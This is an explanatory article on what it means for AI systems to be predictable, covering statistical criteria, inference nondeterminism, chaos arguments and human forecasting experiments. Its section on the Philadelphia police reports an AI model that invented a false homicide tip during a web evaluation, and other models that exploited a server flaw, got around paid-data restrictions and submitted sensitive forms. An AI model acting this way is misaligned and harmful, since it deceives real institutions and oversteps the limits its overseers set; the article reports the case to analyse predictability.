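# Defining the predictability of AI systems: human anticipation and statistical criteria

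## What does it mean to call an AI system predictable?

The predictability of an AI system is the degree to which someone or something can tell in advance how the system will behave. The international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The meaning of "predictable" is less settled, and a system can be predictable in one sense but not in another. Some writers mean that a person can foresee what the system will do. Others mean that the system's recorded behaviour meets a measurable statistical criterion, such as an error rate below 1%, whether or not anybody can foresee a single answer.

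Nobody can foresee the roll of a fair die, for example, but anyone who knows a little probability knows that a six comes up one time in six on average. They can also work out that 6,000 rolls have a 95% chance of producing between about 943 and 1,057 sixes.

A short computer program starts from a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. It then prints the number of steps. Nothing in it is random. It prints 10 when it starts from 26, 111 from 27, and 18 from 28. A person has no good way of guessing the 111 without working through the steps, which is just running the program by hand.

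Comparing the die with the program requires specifying what a person is trying to predict. An *output* is what a system produces in one case, such as a four, the number 111, or a paragraph of text. An *outcome* is a recordable judgement of that output, such as correct or wrong, safe or unsafe. A *rate* is how often an outcome occurs over many cases. A gambler who needs a six cannot foresee the output or the outcome of the next roll, but knows the rate exactly. A user of the program cannot foresee the output either, but if the programmer made no mistake, the user can be nearly certain that the count will be correct, just as people rely on a pocket calculator for answers they don't know in advance.

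A system's output can also be easier to predict than whether that output is correct. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that should route consumer complaints to one of five departments but sends every complaint to the same one. Whether that department is the right one depends on the complaint, and someone who has not read the complaint knows only that 15% of complaints belong there.

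Knowing how often a system succeeds is also much less informative than knowing when it will succeed. Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy it is. Two others fail in ways that no simple rule about bends and fog can describe. A passenger of the first car can look at the map and decide whether to get in, while a passenger of either of those two has only the 62.5% average to go on.

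### Three published definitions

ISO/IEC 22989 defines predictability as the property of an AI system that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". The committee that wrote the standard, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, adapted this definition from ISO/IEC TR 27550, a 2019 report on privacy engineering (building systems that handle personal data properly). The committee's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a working page that sets its definitions side by side, lists that report as the source. In the report, the assumptions were those of "individuals, owners, and operators" about personal data and what a system does with it. For AI, the committee replaced the list of people with "stakeholders" and the personal data with "output".

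The change is bigger than it looks because it removes the grounds people had for their assumptions. An organisation handles personal data largely by rules that it chose and can write down, for example that it deletes records after two years, so someone who has read the rules has grounds for an assumption. Nobody wrote the rules by which a trained neural network turns a scan into a diagnosis, so a stakeholder needs other grounds, which the definition does not supply.

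The definition also leaves open who the stakeholder is. The standard defines a stakeholder as any person, group or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or believe itself to be affected by it. That covers both the developer with a million logged cases and the patient who sees one result. The patient may have no means of knowing what the developer can reliably assume. The definition also sets no threshold for "reliable", and an assumption about the output could concern one case ("this scan will come back as benign") or many ("about three results in a hundred will be wrong"). The committee's note on the change uses the plural "outputs", while the definition uses the singular. The difference may be a slip, but it bears on whether predictability concerns one case or many.

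Both human anticipation and a statistical criterion therefore fit the sentence, but the drafters lean towards the second in the longer clause on AI predictability. They grant that people tend to trust a system when they can infer what it will do in a given situation, even if they cannot explain why, and may stop trusting it when it behaves erratically in cases where the right answer seems obvious. But they argue against basing the definition on human understanding, because it is subjective and a definition should use objective, measurable criteria. They add that many machine-learning methods produce results nobody can foresee, so a statistical guarantee that the behaviour is appropriate may be more useful than foresight.

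Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, put the person at the centre. For them predictability is "a human's ability to foresee the output of an AI". It follows that predictability depends on who is doing the foreseeing. A system can become more predictable with no change to its software, simply because its users get more practice, and less predictable again when new users replace them. In a footnote, Kandul and colleagues allow that a person could forecast an AI's performance just by looking at its past accuracy. This lets statistics back in. A person who reads that a system is right 95% of the time, and therefore bets on "right" every time, will win 95% of the bets without any idea which five cases in a hundred will go wrong. (Their definition speaks of outputs, but the participants in their experiment guessed whether a simulated spacecraft would land successfully,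 which is an outcome.)

Zhou and colleagues define predictability as "the extent to which key validity indicators" of AI systems and their surroundings "can be anticipated", and they don't require a human to do the predicting. Validity indicators are outcomes in the sense above, such as performance and safety. The predictor may be a person, the system itself when it reports its confidence, or a separate model trained on records of past successes and failures, which they call an assessor. On this view, predictability comes in degrees and depends on the problem, the system, the choice of outcome and the kind of predictor allowed. They also give a formula for it.

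There are two reasons to define predictability by outcomes rather than by the whole behaviour. First, some uncertainty is irreducible, meaning that randomness remains however good the predictor is. The exact path of a self-driving car depends on other drivers and pedestrians, and nobody can forecast all of them. Safe arrival is easier to predict because most of that detail doesn't affect it, although another driver's sudden swerve can still cause an accident. Second, people often want outputs they could not have foreseen. Someone who asks a language model to write a wedding invitation hopes for wording they had not thought of.

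The definition leaves open which outcome to predict. A coarse outcome is usually easier to predict, but predicting it gives the user less information. For example, "the car will arrive" is a safer forecast than "the car will arrive without making the passengers sick". A claim that a system is predictable in this sense therefore means little until the person making it names the outcome.

### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

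Statistical criteria for predictability use a few quantities, which one example can illustrate. Suppose a system labels 100 X-rays, 50 sharp and 50 blurred, and gets 45 of the sharp ones and 30 of the blurred ones right. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the outcome is correct, here 75%.

Accuracy describes the system, while calibration and the Brier score, as used in this subject, describe a forecast of how likely each of the system's answers is to be right. *Calibration* is agreement between the forecast probabilities and what happens, so that 80% of the answers given an 80% chance turn out right. Suppose three people forecast whether the X-ray system's answers will be right. Anna knows only its overall accuracy and gives every answer a 75% chance. Ben has noticed the blur in some images, and gives 90% to answers on sharp images and 60% to answers on blurred ones. Carla gives 99%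 to every answer. Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Carla is not, because only 75% of the answers she gave a 99% chance turn out right.

Ben's forecast is still more useful than Anna's because it shows which answers a doctor should check. Anna's forecast lacks this *discrimination*, the ability to give successes higher probabilities than failures.

The *Brier score* takes account of calibration and discrimination together. For each case, take the forecast probability *f*, subtract what happened *o* (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), and square the difference. The score is the average over all *N* cases:

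Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. When Ben gives an answer a 90% probability and it is right, that case contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it is wrong, the case contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The scores over the 100 X-rays are as follows.

| Forecaster | Stated chance that the answer is right | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 90% if sharp, 60% if blurred | Yes | 0.165 |
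| Anna | 75% always | Yes | 0.1875 |
| Carla | 99% always | No | 0.245 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% always | No | 0.25 |

Because Carla is overconfident, she scores only slightly better than someone who claims to know nothing. Zhou and colleagues use the Brier score because it is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster can expect the best score only by stating the true probability.

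A low score is easy to get when an event is rare. A forecaster who gives a six a one-in-six chance on every roll of a fair die will average about 0.139, which is better than Ben's score, even though she can't tell which rolls will be sixes. The useful comparison is with a forecaster who knows only how often the event happens. In the X-ray example that forecaster is Anna, and Ben's score is 0.0225 better than hers because he knows which images are blurred.

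All of these figures also come from past cases, and future cases may differ. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco. Engineers who know that the car will be used in Boston can plan for the different weather. But they usually cannot list in advance what a system will encounter in use, and good accuracy in the laboratory does not mathematically guarantee good accuracy there. This mismatch between test cases and real ones is called distribution shift, and it limits every statistical criterion of predictability.

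### Reliability, explainability and determinism

Predictability is easy to confuse with reliability, explainability and determinism. The AI standard defines reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results", so a car that fails on every foggy road is unreliable in fog, but it is entirely predictable there. Explainability concerns the factors behind a result, usually after the fact, whereas a person can forecast from a track record without knowing any of those factors. Determinism means that the same input always gives the same output, which is true of the step-counting program even though nobody can guess what it will print.

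### What depends on the choice

The choice of definition determines what a person in charge of a system needs to know in order to step in. A driver who must take over from a self-driving car has to see trouble coming on this road, in this weather, with some seconds to spare. The driver cannot tell from an error rate, even a low and well-established one, when to take the wheel. Kandul and colleagues treat foresight as a precondition of human control. Zhou and colleagues add that a human driver can make things worse if they cannot tell early enough which conditions are difficult. The driver needs to predict the outcome in each case, but not every turn of the steering wheel.

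Legal responsibility for damage often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, so the law has to specify who must be able to foresee it. If the standard is what an ordinary user could have foreseen, a great many AI failures will count as unforeseeable. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that people should not be expected to foresee harmful AI actions, and that whether anyone can foresee them depends largely on the diligence of the system's creators. Zhou and colleagues' test would be whether "any available and conceivable diligent method" could have predicted the harm. Developers would find it much harder to escape liability under this test. For example, a company that never checked how its car copes with fog in the mountains could not defend itself by saying that nobody foresaw the accident if ordinary test records would have shown the danger.

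Finally, a tester can certify only what a test can record. After ten thousand trial journeys, the tester can count the failures and set an upper limit on the failure rate for similar journeys. If the records include the weather and the type of road, the tester can also define an operating region, the set of conditions in which the car should behave acceptably. To certify human anticipation, the tester would also have to recruit a panel of people to guess the result of each journey before it ended. The certificate would then apply to people like those on the panel, so a manufacturer that began selling the same car to a different kind of driver would have to repeat the test.

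## Why can the outputs of some AI systems not be foreseen?

A person may be unable to foresee an AI system's output for several unrelated reasons. Most language models generate words partly at random, though an engineer can switch this randomness off. Other obstacles, such as a calculation too long for anyone to do in their head, remain even without randomness.

### Random sampling

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program that runs the model then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers make the draw random because people often want varied answers. Even if the most likely token has a 90% probability at every step, a 100-token answer has only about one chance in 38,000 of containing the most likely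 token at every step.

The unpredictability that comes from drawing tokens at random is easy to remove. The *temperature* setting controls how often the program picks less likely tokens, and at a temperature of 0 it always picks the most likely one.

### Rounding on a busy server

Language models often give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, where the answer should always be the same. In an experiment reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which came up 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

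Rounding can cause a language model to give different answers to the same prompt. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but it gets 0.1 if it calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up long sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token.

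The server's operator could in principle reproduce any answer by resending exactly the same batch of requests. Users cannot see the other requests in the batch, so the variation looks random to them.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the change slowed a workload from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some improvement. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how the method was then added to SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. Engineers can therefore remove this source of variation too, provided they also keep the equipment the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing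 the number or version of the chips can also change the answers.

### Repeatable answers are not foreseeable ones

After the repair, anyone who had read one of the Feynman answers could foresee the other 999 word for word, but someone who had read none could foresee them no better than before. The step-counting program described earlier is another example.

A user may be unable to foresee whether a system will succeed at a task even if its outcomes are consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency by running each task several times, finding the share of successes *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task on which the system succeeds half the time scores 0, and a task on which it always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Suppose a system answers a question correctly on 70% of runs, for a score of 0.16. With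 all randomness removed, it will always answer correctly or always answer incorrectly, and the score will rise to 1, but a user who has not yet seen the answer still won't know whether it will be correct.

Repeatability is useful because a tester can run a case once and know exactly what the system will do when the same case comes up again. But this only works for identical inputs, and people rarely phrase a request the same way twice.

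### Small changes of wording, and the argument from chaos

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". They measure this sensitivity by dividing the agent's accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This ratio doesn't track which tasks the agent solves. An agent that solves 80 of 100 tasks before rewording and a different set of 80 afterwards gets a perfect score, even though it may now fail on as many as 20 tasks it used to solve.

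Developers can reduce sensitivity to phrasing by training on many phrasings, or avoid it by giving the customer a button instead of a text box. They can't eliminate it from a system that accepts free text, because nobody can test every phrasing and some small changes should matter a great deal, such as adding "don't" to "cancel my subscription".

Mathematicians call a system chaotic when tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the result. One example is to take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. Starting from 0.300 and 0.301, the values are 0.994 and 0.996 after three steps, but 0.043 and 0.620 after ten. Yet the long-run frequencies are the same from almost any starting point, with about half of the values above 0.5 and about a fifth above 0.9.

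Musiolik, in *Predictability of AI Decisions*, argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) can be unpredictable in the same way, especially in complex tasks with many inputs. He concludes that where nobody can predict single decisions, people should model the resulting risks statistically. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism* found something similar in language models that reason at length before answering, where small rounding differences early on can lead to quite different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy. In the Feynman case both birthplaces were right, since Queens is part of New York City, but a rounding difference can evidently also change whether an answer is correct.

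This is a good argument against guessing from similar cases, which is how people usually anticipate things. It is a weaker argument for giving up entirely on predicting single decisions. The two sequences above stayed close for several steps, so someone who only needs to know an agent's next action may still be able to foresee it. The frequencies were stable only because the rule never changed, whereas distribution shift can change how often an agent fails.

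### Calculations with no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls the difficulty with the step-counting program *computational irreducibility*, meaning that for some programs, there is no faster way to find the result than to run them. Rice's theorem, a related result in computer science, states that no general method can determine for every program whether it will show a given behaviour, such as ever producing a particular output. Physicists have found comparable limits in theoretical physical systems. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes systems whose future would be unknowable even with complete knowledge of the present. In ordinary chaos, by contrast, more exact measurements allow longer forecasts.

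These results matter less for today's AI than they may seem to. Rice's theorem rules out only a method that would work for all programs, so people can still prove things about a particular one. A language model also does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so anyone with a copy and the exact input can find out what it will write by running it. But this takes as much computation as the original run, and the exact input may not exist until the system has to act.

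Engineers can't remove irreducibility, but they can sometimes get around it by predicting less detail. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that some automata whose individual cells can't be predicted without running every step can still be predicted at a coarser level, because a simpler automaton reproduces their large-scale behaviour.

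### Predicting a more intelligent system

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that some systems would be unpredictable because of their intelligence. His proof concerns superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict the system would do.
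3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

If a club player could predict what IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would play in every position, the player could make the same moves and would be as strong as Deep Blue.

The second and third steps hold only for a person working unaided. Someone with a copy of the program and enough time could predict every move by running it, without becoming any better at chess. One could fairly reply that the copy is doing the predicting, but this limits the conclusion to human anticipation. The proof fails under the definition of Zhou and colleagues, which allows the predictor to be a machine.

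Another limit of the proof is that it only rules out predicting *all* the decisions. A club player can foresee many of Deep Blue's moves, such as recapturing when it has just lost a piece, and the proof is consistent with the player getting 95 moves in 100 right. However, the five misses will tend to include the moves that depend on something the computer calculated and the player overlooked, and those may decide the game.

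Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can be better than random, but claims there is a limit to how good it can get, particularly for a superintelligence in an unfamiliar field. His argument therefore gives no reason to reject statistical criteria and, if anything, makes them more necessary.

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers who tried to imagine a world with superhuman minds felt "an opaque wall across the future". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that intelligence produces "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Deep Blue's developers did not know what it would play on each turn, but they knew it would try to win. A spectator can confidently bet on a much stronger player without foreseeing a single move. As the gap in strength grows, the bet gets safer even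 though the moves get harder to guess. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise increases with the difference in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it, which seems true of the moves but not of the result.

Others have replied to Vinge similarly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that anyone who knew the values of a superintelligence's creators could predict roughly what kind of world it would create, since it would be very good at achieving its goals. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Both replies concern broad outcomes, so they do not conflict with Yampolskiy's claim about specific actions.

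However, chess is a favourable example because everybody knows what a chess computer is trying to do, and the rules prevent it from winning in a harmful way. Yampolskiy points out that outside games, people may know a system's goal only vaguely, and that most ways of reaching a goal have bad side effects. People can be confident that an agent will finish its task without knowing much about what it will do on the way.

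### Outputs that nobody can list

The result of a die roll is unpredictable, but anyone can name the six possibilities beforehand. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, distinguish such cases from *unprestatable* ones, in which nobody can state even the possibilities in advance. Their main example is evolution. Kauffman and Roli argue in an essay, *Biology, not physics, holds the key to reality*, that organisms constantly find new uses for things in ways that nobody could foresee even in principle. Feathers, for instance, probably kept dinosaurs warm long before they helped birds to fly.

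Roli and colleagues hold that current AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but not unprestatable. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) makes a related argument about agents that use software tools. An agent with ready-made tools stays within the existing ideas of its field. One that writes its own tools could in theory go beyond them, but it has to write them with a language model, which is a probabilistic model of what people have already written. It is doubtful that this limits the agent, because a model that samples one token at a time can produce sequences that nobody has written, including new programs.

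The possible text outputs of an AI system are fixed in advance, but there are too many to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, and nobody could go through them all and mark the dangerous ones. The effects of an agent's actions are even harder to foresee because they depend on where the agent acts. The same click can submit a restaurant review on one website and a statement to the police on another.

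Developers can remove this source of unpredictability by restricting what the system can do. For example, a system that can only send a complaint to one of five departments has five possible outputs. Such a restriction makes the system much less useful, which is why people build more open-ended agents. A statistical criterion can cover outputs that nobody listed in advance, as long as someone can recognise and record harmful ones when they occur.

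### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes what can happen when an agent can act on the whole web. The company found that its Claude models had, among other things, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on paid data, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

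In one test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on July 18, the website's records marked it as spam, and the police heard of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

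Yampolskiy's proof does not explain this case, since inventing a false tip does not take great intelligence. Randomness explains part of it, because the testers left the choice of page to chance. But fixing the page and the temperature would only have made the model do the same thing every time. The larger problem was the range of possible actions. Anthropic had tried to list the dangerous ones in its instructions, which barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. But the company acknowledged that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

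Probably no one would have foreseen that a model would make up a witness statement in a Philadelphia murder case. It would have been much easier to predict that a model told to carry out tasks on random web pages would eventually send something false to a real organisation. That more general prediction would have been enough to justify blocking all submissions or keeping the test off the live internet. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

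The case also shows a weakness in statistical criteria. The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. Until someone noticed the tip, any count of harmful runs would have left this one out and understated the failure rate.

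## How well do people foresee what AI systems will get right?

Researchers have asked people to predict outcomes, such as whether an AI system's answer will be right, and compared the predictions with what the system did. People usually do better than chance, but seldom by much, and they often misjudge how good their predictions are.

### Watching a system at work

Kandul and colleagues tested people's foresight with lunar lander, a video game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. They recruited 119 students in Zurich, who first played 30 rounds themselves and then watched recordings of 20 landings by a neural network and 20 by a human player. Each recording stopped between 50% and 75% of the way through, and the student predicted whether the landing would succeed. Students could earn money for correct predictions, but they did not find out after each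 one whether they had been right.

In the recordings, the network and the human player each succeeded in 60% of landings. Only one of the two groups of students knew who was flying. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| | AI succeeded | Human succeeded | AI failed | Human failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who knew who was flying | 61.6% | 69.8% | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Students who did not know | 58.6% | 65.6% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

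Both groups found the AI harder to predict than human players, whether it succeeded or failed. Prejudice about machines can't explain the gap, because it also appeared among students who did not know whether a human or the AI was flying. Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to flying style. Human players often try to steady the spacecraft over the middle of the screen and then bring it down. The network tended to fly outside the flags first and then slide along the ground into position, so someone expecting a human approach could easily misread the attempt halfway through.

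After watching more than half of each flight, the students who knew that the AI was flying predicted about 59% of its landings correctly, counting both successes and failures. The AI landed successfully 60% of the time. The students didn't know that rate, but someone who did could have predicted about as well by saying "success" every time, without watching any of the flights.

However, a person who always predicts success never catches a failure, while the students' predictions did contain some information. In 100 AI landings, 40 of them failures, the students would have foreseen about 22 failures and raised false alarms on about 23 successes. A supervisor who took the controls whenever they predicted a failure would have interrupted slightly more good landings than bad ones and still missed 18 failures. With the human player, the supervisor would have caught 26 failures, with 18 false alarms.

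The students also estimated how many of their predictions were right. Their estimates were close to the truth for the AI and slightly too low for the human player, and they noticed no difference in how well they predicted the two. This worried Kandul and colleagues, since people who don't know about a gap will not try to close it. The students landed successfully in only 10.5% of their own attempts. The better pilots predicted no better than the rest, but they believed more of their predictions were right, by about 2 percentage points for each extra 10 points in their own success rate.

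These results come from one network playing one game that was new to most of the students. Kandul and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were good at predicting how machines would classify images but much worse at predicting what an AI would do in real-time strategy games.

### Should an AI be as predictable as a person?

Kandul and colleagues propose judging whether an AI is predictable enough by comparing it with how predictable people are. Those who call for "sufficient" predictability, including advocates of a legal duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, need a threshold, and researchers have not agreed on one. Anyone can measure the human benchmark by having the same observers watch a machine and a person do the same job. If they predict the machine less well, supervising it is probably harder than supervising the person. In the lunar lander game, observers' predictions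 were almost ten percentage points less accurate for the AI than for people.

The benchmark is better at showing that replacing a person with a machine has made supervision harder than at showing that supervision works. The students failed to foresee about a third of the human player's failures, so an AI that met the benchmark would still have surprised them often. Kandul and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, noting that if people foresee an AI's successes well but miss its errors, its overall predictability could match a human's and still be insufficient.

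The students who served as observers had just spent 30 rounds trying to land the way people do, which may also have made the human player easier for them to predict.

Another limitation is that the experiment held performance equal, whereas people often use an AI because it performs better. Suppose a human operator fails once in ten attempts and an AI once in a thousand. A supervisor who foresees most of the human's failures and none of the AI's will still see far fewer accidents with the AI. Kandul and colleagues accept the need to weigh better performance against lower predictability, but comparing the AI with a person doesn't show how much predictability is worth giving up for a given gain in performance.

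### Judging one answer by another

People who use a language model often have to predict success before it has started. They have seen it handle some tasks and must decide whether to trust it with a different one. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make this jump. Their online survey had three steps:

1. The respondent read a question and stated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly.
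2. The respondent saw how the model had answered a different question.
3. The respondent stated the probability for the first question again.

The survey, which did not name any model, collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most answers did not change anyone's beliefs. People can infer little about a model's arithmetic from its knowledge of a television sitcom, for example. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, on the responses collected so far and used it to pick pairs that were likely to change people's beliefs. As a result, their data contain more generalising than random pairs would have produced.

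BERT could largely predict people's generalisations from the text of the questions. It predicted that respondents were more likely to change their estimates after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). A wrong answer to an easy question seemed especially damaging to people's confidence that the LLM could answer harder ones. One respondent explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

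Using one correct answer to predict another is a sensible way to judge a person, but it can fail with a language model. Llama-2 (70B) correctly worked out who was playing which position after some players on a football team swapped places, then failed on an almost identical problem. It also answered a question about consumer spending correctly, then got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. In both cases, respondents who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second one right.

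In a survey on chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues mixed answers from language models with answers from 15 people, without telling respondents which were which. When respondents were confident that the next answer would be right, people's answers were right more often than the models' answers. The survey is small, but its result agrees with that of the lunar-lander experiment, which used a very different task.

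Difficulty is the most natural guide to what a system will get right. A person who can do hard sums can nearly always do easy ones, and users may expect the same of a machine. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024, in *Nature*) tested this expectation on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions about cities and science, and carried out practical tasks such as reformatting data. The researchers put each question to each model in 15 different wordings and graded about 4.2 million answers. They also used surveys to rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of ordinary people expected to fail it. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 was rated about 35, and unscrambling "efe" into a word about 18.

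Human expectations of difficulty were useful on average. Models gave fewer correct answers as expected difficulty rose, so a person who knew nothing about a model could still make a fair guess at which of two questions it was more likely to get right. But people could not find a level of difficulty low enough for models to be reliably correct, except for GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard ones. The study gives "Add 3913 and 92" as an example of a simple request that a model can get wrong even if it can add 50-digit numbers. The model may get the same sum right when the user types "3913 + 92 =".

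On hard questions, early models often produced nothing that a user could mistake for an answer, so the failure was obvious. Later models nearly always answered, and often gave plausible but wrong answers where earlier models had given none. With few exceptions, models did not decline more often as questions got harder. In a second survey, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple, were the only tasks on which people made this mistake rarely enough for the researchers to describe a safe operating region.

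### How a better model can do worse

When people choose which tasks to give a model, their predictions of what it can do affect how well it performs. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly but no others. Model B also answers every arithmetic question correctly and can do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Model B is therefore at least as good as Model A on every question and better on some.

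Suppose a user has 60 questions on arithmetic, 20 on single-variable calculus and 20 on multivariable calculus. After trying both models, the user correctly concludes that Model A can only do arithmetic. The user also assumes that Model B can do all of mathematics, because it solved a multivariable calculus problem.

| | Questions given to the model | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
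| Model A, used for arithmetic | 60 | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| Model B, used for everything | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Model B, if the user knew about the gap | 80 | 80 | 0 | 100% |

On an ordinary test with all 100 questions, Model B would win by 80% to 60%. In use it does worse, because its user gives it questions that it can't answer. In symbols, the share of correct answers in use is

Performance = Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*)

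where the sum runs over all questions *x*, *t* is 1 if model *f* answers the question correctly and 0 if not, and *h* is the share of the user's requests that consist of that question. An ordinary test uses the same *h* for every model, so a model with a higher or equal *t* on every question can't lose. Once *h* depends on what people believe about the model, it can.

Whether the user should prefer Model A depends on how much harm mistakes do. Model B gives 20 more right answers than Model A, but also 20 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with Model B.

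Vafa and colleagues also prove a general version. When a stronger model correctly answers every question that a weaker one does, some way of assigning questions to the two models makes the weaker one look better, as long as the stronger model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker gets at least one right. The proof assigns the stronger model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right, so they score 0% and 100%. A test ranking therefore cannot guarantee the ranking in use, but the proof doesn't show that reversals are common, since nobody would choose tasks this way on purpose.

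To find out whether real models come close to this, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe about each answer after seeing one other answer, and scored the beliefs as follows:

Score = *y* × *b* + α × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the probability people give to its being right, and α is how many times as much a mistake matters as a correct answer. Dividing the total by the highest possible total makes a perfect score 1. An α of 1 suits someone who will use a model whenever it is more likely than not to be right, and an α of 99 suits someone who wants to be 99% sure. Three of the eight models scored as follows.

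| Model | Wants to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when the penalty for mistakes was small and worst when it was largest. Alpaca, a much smaller model, ranked last with the small penalty and first with the largest.

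The reversal is real but small. With α at 99, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score roughly measures how much people doubted them. It implies that people gave wrong answers from both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right. GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes, but they were no easier to predict. On a second scoring method, GPT-4 still ranked first at the 95% level and came last only at 99%. The scores also describe people's estimated beliefs after seeing a single answer, not their decisions, and someone who has used a model for months has much more evidence to draw on.

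### Confident predictions that turn out wrong

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) describes a game that the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini put online in August 2023. Players read 28 questions and tasks, such as choosing the best move in tic-tac-toe or drawing the word "hello", and estimate the probability that GPT-4 got each one right. The game scores them by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the player gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score, but log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A player who says 50% every time scores 0.69. A player who gives an outcome a probability of 99.9% scores 0.001 if it happens and 6.9 if it doesn't.

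On a results page that Carlini published, the other players' losses average about 1.40 across the 28 questions, twice the 0.69 they would have scored by always saying 50%. The players did worse than 0.69 on 26 questions, all except the capital of France and an integration problem.

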